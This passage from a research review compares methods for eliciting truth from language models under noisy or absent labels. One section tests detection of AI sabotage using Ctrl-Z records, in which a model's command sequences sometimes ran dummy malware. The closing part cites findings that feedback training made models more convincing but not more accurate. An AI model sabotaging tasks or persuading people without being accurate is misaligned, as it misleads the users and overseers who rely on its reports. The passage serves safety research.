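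The reason may be a flaw in the simulation. When teacher i errs, the published rule picks the option i + 1 places after the true one, wrapping around at the end of the list. With two or three options, this gives the right answer for at least one of the three teachers, which is therefore always correct. In PIQA, which has two options per question, the share of right labels would rise from 37% under uniform noise to about two thirds under systematic noise. The results fit this explanation. With ordinary training, the largest student scored 26% on PIQA under uniform noise and 76% under systematic noise.

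On the three datasets with four or five options, REALM's average gain over all model sizes was 6.9 points for uniform noise, 6.4 for asymmetric noise and 7.3 for systematic noise. By that measure, REALM handles asymmetric noise worst, but the differences are small.

Even without the flaw, this noise is only partly systematic. The rule determines which wrong option a teacher gives, but the teacher errs at random. Modeling a rater who is right about every short answer and wrong about every long, incorrect one would require expertise to vary with the input. Ghiasvand and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

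### Elicitation without labels

If the teacher's labels are unreliable, one option is to do without them. Unsupervised elicitation looks inside a pretrained model, or at its predictions, for a consistent way of separating true statements from false ones. Easy-to-hard training instead uses trusted labels on items simple enough for people to judge, and relies on the student to apply the same concept to harder ones. Both had done well on standard tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that those tests were too kind, and built datasets with three features that real tasks are likely to have:

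- Something other than truth stands out more strongly to the model.
- The training examples are nearly all of one kind, such as harmless code.
- Some questions have no answer that the model could know.

Their main unsupervised method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Burns and others in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Write each statement twice, once followed by "true" and once by "false".
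2. Record the model's internal activations for both versions, and subtract the average activation of each group. This removes most of the difference due to the added word itself.
3. Find a direction in the activations along which the two versions receive confident and opposite scores.

CCS gives a statement and its negation scores that act like probabilities, so the two should sum to 1. The scores should also be confident. Scores of 0.95 and 0.05 meet both conditions, while 0.5 and 0.5 are consistent but not confident. Neither condition refers to truth, so other properties can satisfy them perfectly. For example, whether a professor agrees with the statement also changes from yes to no when the statement is negated. CCS replaces the noise model with an assumption that truth is the most prominent property that meets these conditions.

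The researchers compared CCS with several other methods. One used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the paired activations vary most. Another, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, had the model label some examples, then label them again with the first labels in its prompt. The easy-to-hard method trained a probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers also tried to improve on these methods by training one probe on both objectives, and by combining 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some would detect truth. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, which answered without written reasoning.

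#### When something else stands out

In the first test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem. One of the two, chosen at random, also had an irrelevant feature. When that feature was a statement in the prompt that a professor favoured the solution's answer, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how noticeable the feature is to the model, although the experiment did not measure noticeability separately.

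Features that occur naturally in text caused similar failures. LIAR is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except the combinations of PCA probes gave answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones.

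In Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, models were prompted to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit. Most methods produced answers that matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexually explicit content. Bootstrapped prompting was the exception, but no method succeeded on both this dataset and the previous one.

Easy-to-hard training failed on both. Its labels were correct, but they were for statements about the sizes of numbers, which contain no politics or insults. The labels were therefore consistent with truth and with any other concept that agrees with truth on such statements. The long-answer rater's short answers were uninformative for the same reason.

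#### When nearly all examples are alike

The second challenge matters for detecting rare events, such as an AI system attempting sabotage. Canavan and colleagues used records from Ctrl-Z, an earlier project in which a language model ran sequences of computer commands. Some sequences only carried out an ordinary task, while others also downloaded and ran dummy malware. The task was to rank malicious sequences above safe ones, measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious sequence is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

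When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only easy-to-hard training exceeded 0.75, reaching 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. Its training data came from a different task, so the shortage of malicious examples did not affect it. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same study, adds that the unsupervised methods already did poorly with a balanced training set, partly because features such as answer length stood out.

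The Ctrl-Z task may have been easier than a real one because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could therefore have done better by recognising that model's style.

On GSM8K, CCS and PCA got much worse when every training solution was correct, but did as well as with balanced data, or better, when every solution was wrong. If every solution is correct, "true" always follows a correct claim, so subtracting the group averages in step 2 should remove the information about truth along with the added word. The same argument applies when every solution is wrong, and the researchers have no explanation for why the methods didn't get worse in that case.

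#### When there is no answer to find

For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims about what society ought to do. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the politics. Several methods ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. To compare confidence, the researchers calculated the share of the total variance in scores that came from within the mathematics:

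½Var(maths) / [½Var(maths) + ½Var(politics) + ¼(difference in means)²].

If the mathematical scores have a variance of 9, the political scores have a variance of 1, and the averages are equal, the share is 90%. If the two sets of scores look the same, the share is 50%. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%.

A low figure can have two causes. Some methods were confident about political claims, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal ones as correct. Others, including CCS, had mainly learned to tell mathematics from politics, which increases the difference in means. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the second failure results partly from the artificial mixture of the two subjects.

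#### How much the failures prove

No technique did well on all three challenges, and the two attempted improvements helped only in places:

| Challenge | Test | What did best | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other features stand out | LIAR | Combined PCA probes | Failed on Civil Comments |
| Other features stand out | Civil Comments | Bootstrapped prompting | Failed on LIAR |
| Imbalanced training | Ctrl-Z | Easy-to-hard training, 70B model | Scored 0.67 with the 8B model |
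| Impossible questions | GSM8K with politics | None | Relative confidence below 60% |

The failures in these experiments are more informative than the successes, because the researchers had help that a developer would not have. An unsupervised probe finds a direction but does not identify which end means "true", the same ambiguity as the swapped solution in mixture models. The researchers chose the end that scored better, which requires true labels. They also chose which layer of the model to examine by its results on ordinary GSM8K problems.

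The results also matter for refinement and identification, since both methods rely on the student's own concepts. A model may know whether a political statement is true and still answer according to its leaning. But the evidence is indirect, because the study included no fine-tuning and no labels from a flawed teacher. Such labels might have been enough to make the model favour truth over politics. Newer models, or models that reason before answering, might also do better.

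Canavan and colleagues are more concerned that a developer might not notice such a failure. These methods are most useful when nobody has true labels for the task, but without those labels nobody can check the results. A method that had passed on GSM8K could be sorting statements by their politics on the real task.

### Real human errors, and what simulations leave out

Two of these studies also used people. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets that record each annotator's labels. WikiAttack and WikiToxicity contain comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, SentPolarity contains sentences from film reviews, and GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The table gives the accuracy of a student with 250 million parameters:

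| Dataset | Ordinary training, one label per item | REALM, one label per item | Dawid–Skene, all labels | REALM, all labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| SentPolarity | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| GoEmotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

REALM recovered much of the loss on the first three datasets. These are the best results here with naturally occurring errors, but the researchers made the task easier by keeping only the annotators who agreed most and least with the reference labels. On GoEmotions, where trained raters were about equally reliable, REALM made almost no difference, despite a gap of about 8 points to recover. REALM can rely more on good teachers and less on bad ones, but it can't correct an error that all of them make. If the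 reference labels also come from human judgment, a bias everyone shares would not lower the measured accuracy.

Ye and colleagues recruited people to write and compare answers to general instructions under time pressure, and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the student. Iterative label refinement again improved the data and beat DPO. Time pressure produces real human mistakes, but the same people would correct many of them if they had longer. The setup is therefore a less convincing imitation of experts who are wrong even with all the time they want.

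Simulated teachers differ from such experts in several ways. A small model errs mostly because it lacks knowledge or skill, and its mistakes may not follow any rule the student has already learned. But human misconceptions and preferences appear throughout the text used to train language models, so a student may already have concepts of them, and refinement and identification could wrongly select one of those concepts. None of the persona or mathematics experiments used a teacher with a simple, consistent bias of this kind.

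A fixed set of labels also leaves out the student's influence on its teacher. Canavan and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made language models more convincing without making them more accurate. A human error rate measured before such training would therefore underestimate the rate afterwards, even if the people had not changed.
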